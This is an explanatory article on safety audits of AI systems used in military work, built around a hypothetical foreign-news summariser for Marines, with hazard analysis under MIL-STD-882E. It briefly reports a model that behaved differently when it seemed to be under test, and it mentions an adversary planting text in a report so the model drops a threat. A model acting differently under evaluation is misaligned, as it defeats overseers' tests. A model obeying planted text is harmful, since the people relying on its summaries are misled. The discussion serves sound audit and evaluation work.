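# Safety audits of AI systems in military and safety-critical use

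## What a safety audit of an AI system is

A safety audit of an AI system is an independent examination of the harm the system could do in a stated use, and of the evidence that this harm is under control. The auditor then reports whether the system is acceptably safe for that use, is not, or would be if certain conditions were met. Audits matter most for safety-critical systems, those whose failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage.

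A language model that summarises foreign-language reports for military analysts and flags possible threats does not steer vehicles or fire weapons. But if its summary describes a convoy as carrying weapons when the original report said it was carrying wounded people, an analyst may pass the mistake on to someone who decides where to fire.

*Can AI be Auditable? (2025)* defines an audit, in any field, as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against existing standards. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes stricter requirements in aerospace. Auditors come from outside, follow a traceable process under a standard or certification framework, and test at the level where the fault would occur, which means testing the whole system for faults of the whole system. The paper's example is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which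 crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The manufacturer had updated and deployed control software without adequate review, and the pilots had not been properly trained to counter its errors. A test of the software alone would have missed the lack of training. Similarly, testing only the summarising model would not show how an analyst performs with forty summaries to clear in an hour.

Much of what is called AI auditing does not meet these conditions. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and found only 58 that treated how parts are combined into a system as central to an AI audit. Nearly two-thirds of those proposed a method rather than applying an existing one.

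### How an audit differs from its neighbours

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, and developers and researchers use the scores to compare models. Evaluation is a broader term. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses it for any systematic assessment of a system's capabilities, behaviour, safety or effects in the world, and notes that developers who talk of "evals" usually mean benchmarks. A model evaluation produces measurements, which a developer may use when deciding whether to release a model. An audit has to go further and determine whether a measured error rate is tolerable in, for example, an intelligence analyst's work.

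*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits for the companies that build the most capable models. It distinguishes evaluation from verification, which means confirming whether a specific claim is true. Auditors would do both, so that buyers, insurers, regulators and company boards could rely on a conclusion they could not have reached themselves. The proposed audits cover whole companies, and the paper acknowledges that someone must still assess how a model behaves in a particular high-risk setting. The audit of the military summariser is an assessment of this narrower kind.

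In certification, an authority finds that a particular design meets a written standard, and operators and the public rely on that finding. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, gives the example of aviation, where the authority approves one vehicle design against specific airworthiness requirements and nobody certifies a "generic" vehicle for all purposes. An audit report can supply evidence for a certificate, but generative models have few standards to certify against. Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted set of audit criteria for the most capable systems, and Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, remark that many researchers still assume they know unsafe behaviour when they see it.

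Organisation-wide risk management, the subject of the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, is the continuous process of identifying and handling all of an organisation's risks. It produces policies, assigned duties and a running record, which the organisation's leadership relies on. Khlaaf complains that people confuse it with risk assessment, which examines one system and is only a component of the larger process. A ministry's risk management could be excellent on paper even if it deployed a summariser that reported targets that did not exist.

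The terms "audit" and "assurance" do not yet have settled meanings. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for examining the technology and "assurance" for examining both the technology and the process behind it, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. A reader who finds either word in a contract should check what the examiners actually did.

### Hazard, risk, fault and failure

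Safety engineers use these words more strictly than most people do. A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm. Risk combines the severity of that harm with its likelihood. Khlaaf takes the definitions of error, fault and failure from an international vocabulary of software engineering. An error is a wrong state of the system or a human action that gives an incorrect result, a fault is the error as it appears in the software, and a failure is the system's inability to do what it should within its specified limits.

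Suppose an engineer makes an error by setting the summariser's input limit too low. This creates a fault in the software, which cuts off the end of long reports. A failure occurs when the software drops a final paragraph that warns of an ambush, and the summary omits the threat. The hazard is that analysts plan from summaries that leave threats out. The risk combines how bad the result could be with how often it might happen.

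Auditors start from hazards because the path from a single failure to an accident is often hard to trace. Generative models give them another reason, because a model can hallucinate, producing a statement that is false or that its source does not support, even when all its code works as intended. An auditor who looked only for software faults could therefore miss the main danger.

### Safety, alignment and security

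In AI research, "safety" often means alignment, the effort to make a system's goals and behaviour match human values and intentions. Khlaaf objects that this confuses two kinds of requirement that engineers keep separate. System requirements specify what people want the system to do, while safety requirements limit the harm it may do to others, including when it works as intended.

She gives the example of an automated car approaching a turn. The system requirement is that the car move into the correct lane for the turn. The safety requirement is that it not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force any other road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that reaches the correct lane by swerving across a motorcyclist's path has met the system requirement but broken the safety requirement. For the summariser, a system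 requirement might be that each summary report every threat in the original, and a safety requirement might be that no summary name a person or place as a threat unless the original does. A model that flags everything would do well on the system requirement but badly on the safety requirement.

An alignment researcher could fairly answer that human values include not hurting motorcyclists, so a properly aligned car would avoid hurting them. Khlaaf anticipates something like this, arguing that even a system built to well-meant specifications can cause harms nobody explored, and so needs a risk assessment however good the intent behind it. That seems right for audits, whether or not one accepts her broader objection to the word "alignment". Evidence that a model follows its instructions is useful to an auditor, but it doesn't show how third parties are affected when the model follows them.

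Safety work protects people and their surroundings from the system, while security work protects the system from outside threats, above all adversaries who want to steal its data, corrupt it or shut it down. Trail of Bits' *We need a new way to measure AI security*, the firm's announcement of its AI assurance practice, likewise says that safety and security are not interchangeable and need separate assessments. The two can still overlap. If an enemy plants a sentence in a report so that the model leaves out a troop movement, the attack is a security problem, and the danger to soldiers who then run into those troops is a safety problem. Khlaaf therefore allows a safety assessment to include security threats as one type of hazard.

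Red teaming means different things in security and in AI. In security, a red team stages a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect it and respond. In AI, red teaming has come to mean probing a model for harmful or faulty output, which Khlaaf thinks would be better described as "boundary testing" or "stress testing". The AI version produces a collection of bad outputs and the inputs that provoked them, which developers use to decide what to fix. Its advantage over a benchmark is that testers can adapt to the system. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean that the risk is low, and that results vary with the team's make-up and instructions, the number of rounds and the tools the model can use. A buyer who reads that a supplier has "red-teamed" its product should ask which meaning applies, because probing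 a model does not test whether the organisation would notice an intruder.

### Why reading the code cannot settle the matter

A generative model produces text, images or code by predicting likely output from patterns in its training data. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. The software picks one, usually one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A summary takes hundreds of these steps. No step checks the text against the facts, so a fluent summary can contain something that was not in the original report.

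The calculation depends on a very large number of numerical settings, called parameters. Their values come from training rather than from an engineer's choices. A program gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next token with the actual one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve that prediction. It repeats this over an enormous body of text.

A model's design, as Khlaaf puts it, fixes how the model learns but not what it will learn. That depends mostly on the data. This undercuts much established practice. With conventional software, an auditor can inspect the code and sometimes prove mathematically that a dangerous state will never arise. But the summariser's code would look the same whether or not training had taught the model to tell a military exercise from an attack. Khlaaf wrote in 2023 that equivalent proof techniques for learned models did not yet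 exist or were still in development.

Auditors still need to read the code around the model. Khlaaf mentions an automated-driving case in which an invalid number in the software caused uncontrolled acceleration, a conventional fault that inspection can find. To check the model itself, auditors have to test its behaviour repeatedly, because one successful test shows very little. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI, points out in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that the same input can give different outputs depending on the model's version, its settings or chance.

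### The stages of an audit

Brundage and colleagues describe a general workflow of scoping, access, evidence gathering, analysis, verification, monitoring and reporting. Khlaaf describes the hazard analysis that belongs in the middle of that workflow. An audit of the summariser would combine these steps with tests of the whole system, in roughly this order.

| Stage | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
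| 1. Set the scope and agree access | The intended use, as the developer and buyer describe it | A statement of the conditions of use (the operational design domain), a list of exclusions, and terms of access |
| 2. Find hazards and rank their risk | The scope statement and knowledge of the analysts' work | A list of hazards with severity and likelihood, and the safety requirements that follow |
| 3. Measure errors | The hazard list and a sample of realistic reports | Error rates for each kind of mistake, with their uncertainty |
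| 4. Test human review | Summaries with known errors, and the analysts who will use the system | The share of errors that reviewers catch |
| 5. Check the components | Security controls, data, supplier terms, update procedures and logs | Weaknesses that could undo the earlier results |
| 6. Judge the remaining risk | All the findings, and the fixes made so far | A conclusion with its conditions, often argued in a safety case |
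| 7. Report and monitor | The draft conclusion and the developer's factual corrections | A report, and a list of changes that would void it |

The stages are less strictly ordered than they look in a table. In Khlaaf's hazard analysis, the developer puts a mitigation in place, the assessors recalculate the risk, and they repeat this until no unacceptable risk is left. If the hazard is that the system invents targets, for example, the developer might display the original sentence beside every flagged threat. The auditors would then return to stages 3 and 4 to see whether analysts catch more of the invented targets than before.

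Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors write down their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results, so that nobody can change them afterwards. The report they recommend states the scope, what the auditors left out and why, the level of confidence, the conclusions with any reservations, the reasoning, and recommended fixes. It should also state the assumptions behind the conclusion, because an update to the model can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks. The board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators receive the full report, while outsiders get a summary.

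### Who commissions audits, and how much their methods can bear

*We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, by BABL AI, a firm that sells AI audits, takes the term "engaging party" from the international assurance standard ISAE 3000. The engaging party commissions the work and may be the organisation being examined, a regulator or a third party.

The developer usually commissions the audit of a commercial model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, says companies do this to confirm their own findings, to add an independent method, and to bring in expertise they lack. A buyer can also make an audit a condition of purchase. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to do so, with particularly strong requirements in health and defence. Regulators can examine a system themselves and, according to Vadlamani and colleagues, typically see more of its inner workings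 than outside researchers, who can only send inputs and study outputs.

A legislature could make audits compulsory, but in late September 2026 NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported that no law yet required outside evaluation of the large developers' models and that the European Union's AI Act only recommends it. The same week, executives of six American companies signed a White House document that included a voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

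They were promising to use methods whose limits evaluators openly acknowledge. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to generalize results beyond the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford, said that each step from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds sources of variation to the result. "It's a mess," she said. This is a problem because auditors following aerospace practice are supposed to gather their evidence from the whole system.

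Some models also behave differently when their input looks like a test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the evaluation firm Apollo Research concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence of a Claude 4.6 model's alignment, because the model's output so often included remarks that it was being evaluated. It is unclear how much this matters for a model that only summarises, but it is a reason to test with realistic reports.

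Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight evaluation suites and judged them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophic ones.

Evaluators are also short of time and access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to five business days of access to OpenAI's Astra model before its release but got four. According to the voluntary standard it follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user and that assessments were one-off snapshots. They wrote that auditing in their full sense did not yet exist.

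None of the evaluators concluded that testing is worthless. Mallen thought there was by then fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals, and Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce called evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has about safety. Governments are trying to improve the methods. According to NAAIMES (2026), their joint network of AI testing bodies now focuses on the science of evaluation. UK AISI (2026), the British member, reports that the network completed its first best-practice guidance for outside evaluators in 2026.

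## Defining the use, users and operating conditions to be audited

An audit starts with an agreement about exactly what the auditors will judge. The claim "the summariser is safe" cannot be tested, because no result could show it to be false. A testable claim, with invented figures, would be that when trained analysts aboard a ship use the current version on news articles of up to 2,000 words in Korean, Tagalog or Indonesian, at most one summary in a thousand identifies a person or place as a threat when the original article does not. A team could test this by collecting articles and running the model. A reader can also see that the claim does not cover Arabic or radio transcripts.

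In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, asked the public how to hold the makers of AI systems to account. Under its working definition, audits measure performance against accepted benchmarks. Khlaaf, in *Trail of Bits’s Response to NTIA AI Accountability RFC*, objected that audits should instead test verifiable claims, and that the definition left out independence. A benchmark may be too narrow for the claim or irrelevant to it. Suppose the supplier's model leads a benchmark of English news summaries. The score could be accurate without giving a buyer any evidence of how well the model handles Tagalog articles on troop movements. Khlaaf would still accept benchmarks as evidence if someone states which claim they support. Brown and Khlaaf, in *Trail of Bits’s Response to OSTP National Priorities for AI RFI*, the firm's submission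 to the White House science office, add that a claim must be precise enough to be falsifiable and may hold only within its stated scope. The main theme of Trail of Bits's response to NTIA is that there can be no accountability or regulation without a defined context.

The firm sells such assessments, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But a former chief AI officer of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency reached much the same conclusion from the buyer's side. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, he urges the Pentagon to accredit models for specific uses rather than give them a blanket "safe for government" seal.

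Writing a good claim takes some knowledge of the model. Risk assessors normally know roughly what a system can do and how it fails. Khlaaf points out that nobody yet fully understands this for generative models, so she recommends testing capabilities in the specific application before assessing risk. The auditors might try the summariser on fifty articles in each language and find that it often confuses who attacked whom in the Korean articles, where writers can leave out the subject of a sentence. They would then narrow the claim or ask for a fix. The team has to keep these trial articles out of the main test, because otherwise it would be testing the claim on the same articles it used to write it.

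### From roads to language models

Engineers of automated cars call the stated conditions of use an operational design domain (ODD). Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka (2018), in *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios*, a report for the US road-safety regulator, describe it as the conditions in which the developer intends a driving feature to work, such as road types, speeds, lighting and weather. They sort these conditions into six categories: physical infrastructure, operational constraints, objects, connectivity, environmental conditions and zones. A feature for traffic jams might have a domain of slow, dense traffic on motorways in daylight. The developer specifies the domain, and the car should be able to detect when it has left that domain. The specification needs to be precise. "Rain", for example, covers everything from drizzle to a downpour, so someone has to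 decide how much rain the domain includes.

Khlaaf extended the idea beyond categories such as road surface, which do not apply to a chatbot, to cover AI in general. She did so because a general-purpose model has too many possible applications for anyone to assess the risks of all of them. Aviation authorities certify one aircraft design at a time, and she sees no reason why AI auditors should have to evaluate a model for every conceivable task before assessing it for one.

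Each intended use needs its own risk assessment, even when several uses share the same model. A model that confuses a labour strike with a military one may cost the reader of a market newsletter some money. The same mistake in a ship's threat briefing could lead to an armed patrol.

The comparison with aviation is imperfect because an airliner's construction restricts how it can be used, whereas a language model accepts whatever text a user types. The limits of an AI system's domain therefore depend much more than an airliner's on what people and the surrounding software allow.

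### The Marines' summariser

*Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* (O'Donnell, 2025), in MIT Technology Review, describes a test of generative AI in intelligence work. According to its opening, which the trade site OODA Loop reproduced, about 2,500 members of the 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit spent much of 2024 aboard three ships in the Pacific, training off South Korea, the Philippines, India and Indonesia. The Marines responsible for sorting foreign intelligence and warning their superiors of possible local threats used generative AI in that work for the first time.

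DefenseScoop's *Marines use generative AI tech during long deployment to the Pacific* describes one tool in more detail. Captain Kristin Enzenauer told reporters that software from Vannevar Labs found and summarised mentions of the unit in foreign media. Her team presented the results to commanders "probably biweekly".

The table applies Khlaaf's five categories to a summariser of this kind. Its entries are plausible examples for an audit and do not come from the Marine Corps.

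| Category | What it covers | Entry for the summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field and task in which people use the system | Defence: summarising published foreign news in Korean, Tagalog and Indonesian, and flagging possible threats to the unit |
| Users and agents | People who build, own, run or check the system, and people whose data it processes or whom its output concerns | Analysts who run the model and check its flags; commanders who read the results; the supplier; people whom the articles name |
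| Vector | The parts of the system through which harm can arise or spread | Training data; incoming articles; the model; the screen that shows summaries and flags; updates from the supplier |
| Protected characteristics | Personal attributes that may make some groups more exposed to harm | Language, national or ethnic origin, religion and political opinion |
| Assets | Things whose theft, corruption or loss could affect safety | Search terms that could reveal the unit's plans; stored summaries; the model; computing power aboard; the analysts' time |

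Khlaaf tells assessors to go through every category, including those that seem to carry no risk, and to consider how they interact. The results become columns in a hazard table. Protected characteristics, for instance, can matter even in a threat briefing. If the model handles one regional language badly, it might describe a funeral procession as a hostile march. Such errors would fall mostly on that language's speakers, and an average error rate over all the articles would hide them. The entry for users matters because a commander who reads only the summary never sees the wording of the articles behind it. Khlaaf also wants assessors to specify what the human in the loop must do, since a vague role obscures the risks.

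But her five baseline categories have no direct equivalent of the driving categories for environmental conditions and operational constraints. She invites assessors to add categories, and for the summariser they should add one for working conditions: the length of the articles, the number of summaries each analyst handles in an hour, and what happens when the ship loses its connection.

### Uses outside the domain

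The scope statement should also list the uses it excludes. For the summariser, these would include choosing a target, confirming a person's identity, recommending an attack, and passing on a flag before an analyst has read the original article. The auditors would probably also exclude scoring how hostile foreign coverage is. In comments published by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf called such sentiment analysis highly subjective and said even people would struggle to do it from media alone.

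A use is not in scope just because the system is capable of it. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), which applies the ODD to agents that run on language models, gives the example of a robot that can cross a crowded hospital corridor, though hospital policy bars it from doing so at certain hours. If the robot goes in anyway, every later safety guarantee no longer holds. Similarly, if an analyst asked the summariser where a militia was hiding, it might name a building, perhaps correctly, but the audit would give nobody grounds to act on the answer.

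A ban on targeting also has to cover what other people do with a summary after the analyst receives it. Suppose a planner copies "armed convoy, coastal road, 0600" from a summary into a list of possible targets. The model's output has then contributed to target selection, even though nobody asked the model to choose a target. The scope statement could forbid this, or allow it only after an analyst has confirmed the wording against the original.

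### How use drifts

People find new uses for a general-purpose tool. Major Victor Castro, a communications officer in the same unit, told DefenseScoop that the Marines also used a generative model to summarise situation reports, and he described such help on both unclassified and classified systems. An audit of the model's use for summarising foreign news would not cover this, because the documents, their secrecy and the consequences of an error are all different.

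The Marine Corps has since gained GenAI.mil, which its AI lead, Captain Christopher Clark, described to DefenseScoop as the first true "enterprise solution" for its users, meaning a tool for the whole service. By March 2026, the U.S. Marine Corps' *Generative & Agentic AI Workshop* (2026) also covered agents, AI systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Users may be able to put a general-purpose tool to a new use just by pasting in a different document, although these developments are not evidence that a Marine used an approved tool for an unapproved purpose.

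Supplier and customer may also disagree about the limits on use. Army Times reported that in 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, refused the Pentagon's demands to allow wider use of the company's technology. In automated driving, the developer specifies the operating domain, but military auditors may find that the supplier's terms, the contract and the unit's orders each permit different uses. Auditors should get the parties to agree on one list of permitted uses before testing starts.

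Even in driving, the limits of the operating domain are uncertain. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) attributes this to traffic being an open world, where almost anything can happen at any time, and argues that automated vehicles therefore need monitoring. A car can at least measure its speed and sense rain, but a language model receives only text, which often doesn't reveal the user's purpose. For example, an analyst who wants background and a planner who wants a target could both ask, "Which of these three villages is most likely to shelter the group?"

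The developer can make most new uses impossible by giving the summariser no box for free questions, accepting articles only from approved feeds and rejecting untested languages. The three-layer architecture applies a similar rule to agents, cutting a proposed plan down to the part that lies inside the domain. For the uses that remain possible, managers can compare the tool's logs with the scope statement. Experts have traditionally written the ODD by hand early in development, but *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes a mathematical method for deriving it from data alone. That method would need care with the summariser, because a domain derived from its logs would include every habit the analysts had picked up, including the unsafe ones.

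### The case for testing general properties too

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give a reason to audit a model itself when nobody can foresee all its uses. A general-purpose tool supports many applications and so faces more demands than any one of them, which means it should meet a higher standard of assurance. They also explain that such an audit is hard because the hazards depend on the use, so auditors would have to consider every function and every setting. Auditors could instead hold the model to broad rules, such as honesty and fairness, but these would be less focused on specific hazards.

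The equivalent in driving is the fully automated, or level 5, car. According to the abstract in iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*, the international standard for describing ODDs treats such a car's domain as unlimited and applies mainly to levels 3 and 4, where the domain is limited.

Still, some faults affect a model in every use. If it invents names when it translates Tagalog, both the military summariser and a hospital's admissions software will have the problem. Testing for this once saves each buyer from repeating the work and gives some protection in uses that nobody has declared. Auditors who examine a whole developer are well placed to do it. Khlaaf herself accepts that the same risk can appear in several applications, though its source and consequences may differ. General tests therefore seem worthwhile, and a bad enough result could be a reason to reject a model outright. A good result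 cannot justify approval by itself, because an error rate that is acceptable in a travel guide may be too high for a list of suspected bombers.

### Very small domains

Auditors could also divide the domain more finely. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) proposed micro-operational design domains, or micro-ODDs, for self-driving cars. The paper examined a mathematical model that can prove certain driving behaviour safe, such as keeping a minimum following distance. If the proof must allow for the worst brakes, road and weather all at once, the car must become very cautious, and in some situations no proof is possible. Dividing the operating space lets engineers use separate assumptions for each part, so a car could follow more closely on a dry road than on ice. The proof then depends on the car correctly recognising which micro-ODD it is in.

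Bloomfield and Rushby use micro-ODDs to choose between backup safety systems. Radar with emergency braking may suit dense traffic, while using cameras to look further ahead and adjusting the speed would be better on a highway. A detector would identify the current micro-ODD and select the matching backup. The detector needs assurance too, but Bloomfield and Rushby think its task may be simple enough to do without AI.

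Their proposal is about backup systems rather than audits of language models, but auditors could adapt it. Short Korean news reports might form one domain and long Indonesian opinion columns another, each with its own measured error rate and check. A fluent Korean speaker on board could read the original of every flagged report, while flagged Indonesian columns might need a second translation. Fairly simple software could sort most articles by language and length and reject any that don't fit a tested domain.

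Testing each domain separately takes a lot of work. Three languages, three types of source and two ranges of length make eighteen domains. At 500 articles each, the auditors would need 9,000 articles and people able to check the summaries against them. Some articles would also fit more than one domain, such as a Korean report that quotes an Indonesian official at length. Even sorting every article correctly would not show whether a person is reading the summary for background or to choose a target.

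## Finding hazards and ranking their risk

Once the auditors have agreed on a scope, they look for ways the system could hurt someone within that scope and decide which to deal with first. Engineers call this a hazard analysis. For each hazard, the team records the hazard itself, its source, its trigger and its possible effect. They rate how severe the effect would be and how often it might happen, and combine the two ratings into a code called the hazard risk index. The team then chooses a mitigation, a change that makes the harm less severe or less likely, and rates the hazard again with the mitigation in place.

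For the summariser, one hazard is that analysts receive summaries containing threats that are not in the articles. The source is hallucination by the model. The trigger might be an article about a naval parade that shares many words with reports of attacks. The effect might be that a patrol mistakes the crowd for a hostile force and opens fire. "The model hallucinates" would be a poor entry because it leaves out who reads the output and what they do next.

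### The military standard

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually known as MIL-STD-882E, sets out this method for American defence systems. It rates the severity and probability of a mishap, an unplanned event that causes death, injury, illness or damage. An auditor therefore has to estimate how often a threat invented by the model would get someone killed, which is much less often than the model invents one.

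The standard has four severity categories. A hazard belongs in a category if it could produce any one of the results in that row.

| Severity | Harm to people | Harm to the environment | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible | $10 million or more |
| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Significant but reversible | $1 million to $10 million |
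| 3 Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | Moderate and reversible | $100,000 to $1 million |
| 4 Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

It defines frequency in words. "Remote", for example, means unlikely but possible during the life of an item. An optional appendix gives example numerical bands, which the matrix below includes.

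| Frequency | Example band | 1 Catastrophic | 2 Critical | 3 Marginal | 4 Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
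| E Improbable | Under 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Under the standard, a hazard that could kill someone and would do so occasionally gets the risk assessment code 1C, which is High. Level F is for hazards that the designers have eliminated. Training and warnings cannot move a hazard to F.

The Department of Defense ranks mitigations from most to least effective. The designers should first try to remove the hazard, for instance by leaving out the summariser's threat flags. If they cannot, they should change the design to reduce the risk, perhaps by having the model pick sentences from the article rather than write its own. The third option is to add engineered features that interrupt the chain of events, such as software that blocks any flag without a matching sentence in the article. Warning devices come fourth, and procedures and training come last.

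For catastrophic and critical hazards, the standard advises against relying on procedures and training alone. Having an analyst check a generative model's output is a procedure, so a supplier who offers nothing else for a hazard that could kill people is relying on the weakest kind of mitigation.

The team must then use analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection to confirm that the mitigation works. It also keeps the first risk rating as a baseline, so that later readers can see how much of the claimed safety depends on the mitigation.

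### Which edition is in force

The department issued an amended version, Change 1, on 27 September 2023. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) lists the amendments. The main ones define civilian harm and add reducing it to the requirements that a programme should identify. The definition covers civilian deaths and injuries, destruction of civilian property and, where practicable, damage to the services that civilians depend on. None of the listed amendments changes the severity categories or the matrix.

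According to DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024), a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024, but the Air Force would draft a new edition, 882F, only if the group recommended it and a standards council approved. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists Change 1 as the current version.

### How the standard treats software

The matrix requires a frequency, but the Department of Defense says that the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot come from historical data. A pump maker can count how many pumps of one type broke last year, but most software is written for one application and has no comparable record.

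The standard therefore classifies software by how much control it has. The five categories run from autonomous software, which acts before anyone can intervene, through semi-autonomous, redundant and influential software, to software with no effect on safety. A second matrix combines the control category with severity to give a software criticality index from 1 to 5. Under the standard, this index sets how much analysis and testing the software needs but does not measure risk. Software with an index of 4 needs safety-specific testing, while software with an index of 1 needs analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code, as well as in-depth testing.

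The summariser is hard to categorise, but a cautious auditor would put it in the semi-autonomous category, which gives a catastrophic hazard an index of 1. The tool only informs people, as software in the "influential" category does, but that category covers information whose misuse would have marginal or negligible results. The "redundant" category includes information used to make critical decisions, but it assumes several independent ways to catch an error, and analysts who read only the summaries have none.

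The developer would then have to analyse the code, but doing so reveals little about what a language model has learned. If the required work at this index is missing or incomplete, the standard requires the programme to record the software's contribution to risk as High. The programme manager must then either pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of a High risk.

### The Codex analysis

Codex was a language model that OpenAI trained further on public code to write programs. In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) adapted the military method to Codex. Their paper is an early case of hazard analysis for a generative model. They assessed the service through which outside users would send requests to Codex and receive code.

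The team first tested what Codex could do. It handled two or three interdependent variables fairly well but struggled with four or more. It failed at tasks in which several processes run at once, and it could not plan a program spread over several modules. Changing one word in a request could determine whether the code was correct. The team used these results in its frequency ratings. For example, it rated Codex as improbable to help someone build a weapons system, because the model could write only small, tightly specified pieces of code.

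The standard severity categories did not cover some of the harms they were considering, so they wrote new ones without dollar thresholds. "Critical" included incitement, manipulation, radicalisation or discrimination that might hospitalise several people, and errors with serious consequences for many people. "Marginal" was renamed "Major" and included errors with serious consequences for a few people. False information that did no harm, such as a wrong answer about whom a celebrity was dating, did not count.

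Khlaaf and colleagues give three worked examples. In one, the hazard was that Codex would write code that encoded bias, such as a program that assumed there were only two genders. In another, it was that Codex would respond to a user's buggy code with more bugs, some of which could expose the software's eventual users to attack. The team rated both hazards 2B, "unacceptable", which in their table means that operations should stop. The mitigations for bias included usage policies, blocked outputs and better-chosen training data. Those for bugs included further training of the model and tools that scan code for faults. With these mitigations, both ratings fell to 2C, which was still "undesirable" and needed a decision from senior management.

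The team first rated the weapons hazard 1E, then lowered it to 3E after proposing limits on how many requests a user could make and how many helper functions the model would write. This change is hard to follow, because a limit on requests should make harm less frequent, yet the frequency rating stayed the same and the severity fell by two categories. The team acknowledges that how far each mitigation lowers the index is an open question and that numerical data were not always available, so the ratings are best read as structured expert judgement.

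In her 2023 paper, Khlaaf criticised the Codex framework for being unclear about how to apply it across many uses, and for listing sources of hazard too general to search systematically. She proposed searching by the categories of the operational design domain instead. Her hazard table includes a skin-cancer classifier whose training data under-represented some groups. The trigger is its use on skin that is not white, the protected characteristic is race, and the effect is a missed cancer. She rated this hazard 2B. She also broadened "Critical" to include discrimination and manipulation that may cause mental or physical harm, even if no one is hospitalised. She restored loss of assets as a type of harm.

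Definitions of the frequency labels also differ between sources. In an informal example, Khlaaf defines "occasional" as from one in a thousand to one in ten, a range that the military appendix divides between "occasional" and "probable". Two teams using different definitions could therefore agree on a hazard's frequency and still give it different codes.

### Why listing failed parts is not enough

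Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is an older way to look for hazards. Engineers list a system's parts, ask how each could fail, and trace the effects of each failure. It works well for hardware because parts wear out or break at random, and manufacturers can measure how often. An engineer who knows how often a ship's disk drives fail on average can work out how many spares the summariser's server needs.

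Software does not wear out. Khlaaf explains that its failures are systematic, meaning they come from a design mistake and recur under the same conditions until someone changes the design. For example, two parts of a program might wrongly change the same value at the same time. Counting random failures would not reveal that mistake. Learned models have the same problem, and their varying output makes it worse.

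An FMEA table could accurately list "model invents a threat" as a failure of the model, but the entry would lack a stable failure rate. FMEA is useful for a disk drive because the drive fails at roughly the same rate wherever it is installed. A model might invent threats in one in a thousand summaries of Korean news and far more often in summaries of Tagalog news. FMEA also examines one part at a time, so it misses accidents in which every part works as designed. Khlaaf would keep FMEA for component defects, within a wider analysis of the system.

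### Looking for unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the idea that accidents happen when the people and machines in charge of a process fail to keep it within safe limits. It has four stages. The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then diagram who or what controls each process, including the commands sent and the feedback returned. Next, they ask how each command, called a control action, could become unsafe. Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe action.

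The third stage asks the same four questions about every control action. Suppose the action is "the analyst sends a threat warning to the commander". It could be unsafe in these ways:

- The analyst does not send a warning when there is a real threat.
- The analyst sends a warning about a threat that does not exist.
- The warning arrives after the patrol has left.
- The warning stays in force for days after the threat has gone, and the unit keeps treating a fishing village as hostile.

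An FMEA of the model would not find the third case, because it could happen without any error by the model. Even if the summary is accurate and the analyst is careful, an urgent summary could wait behind thirty others if the screen lists them by time of arrival.

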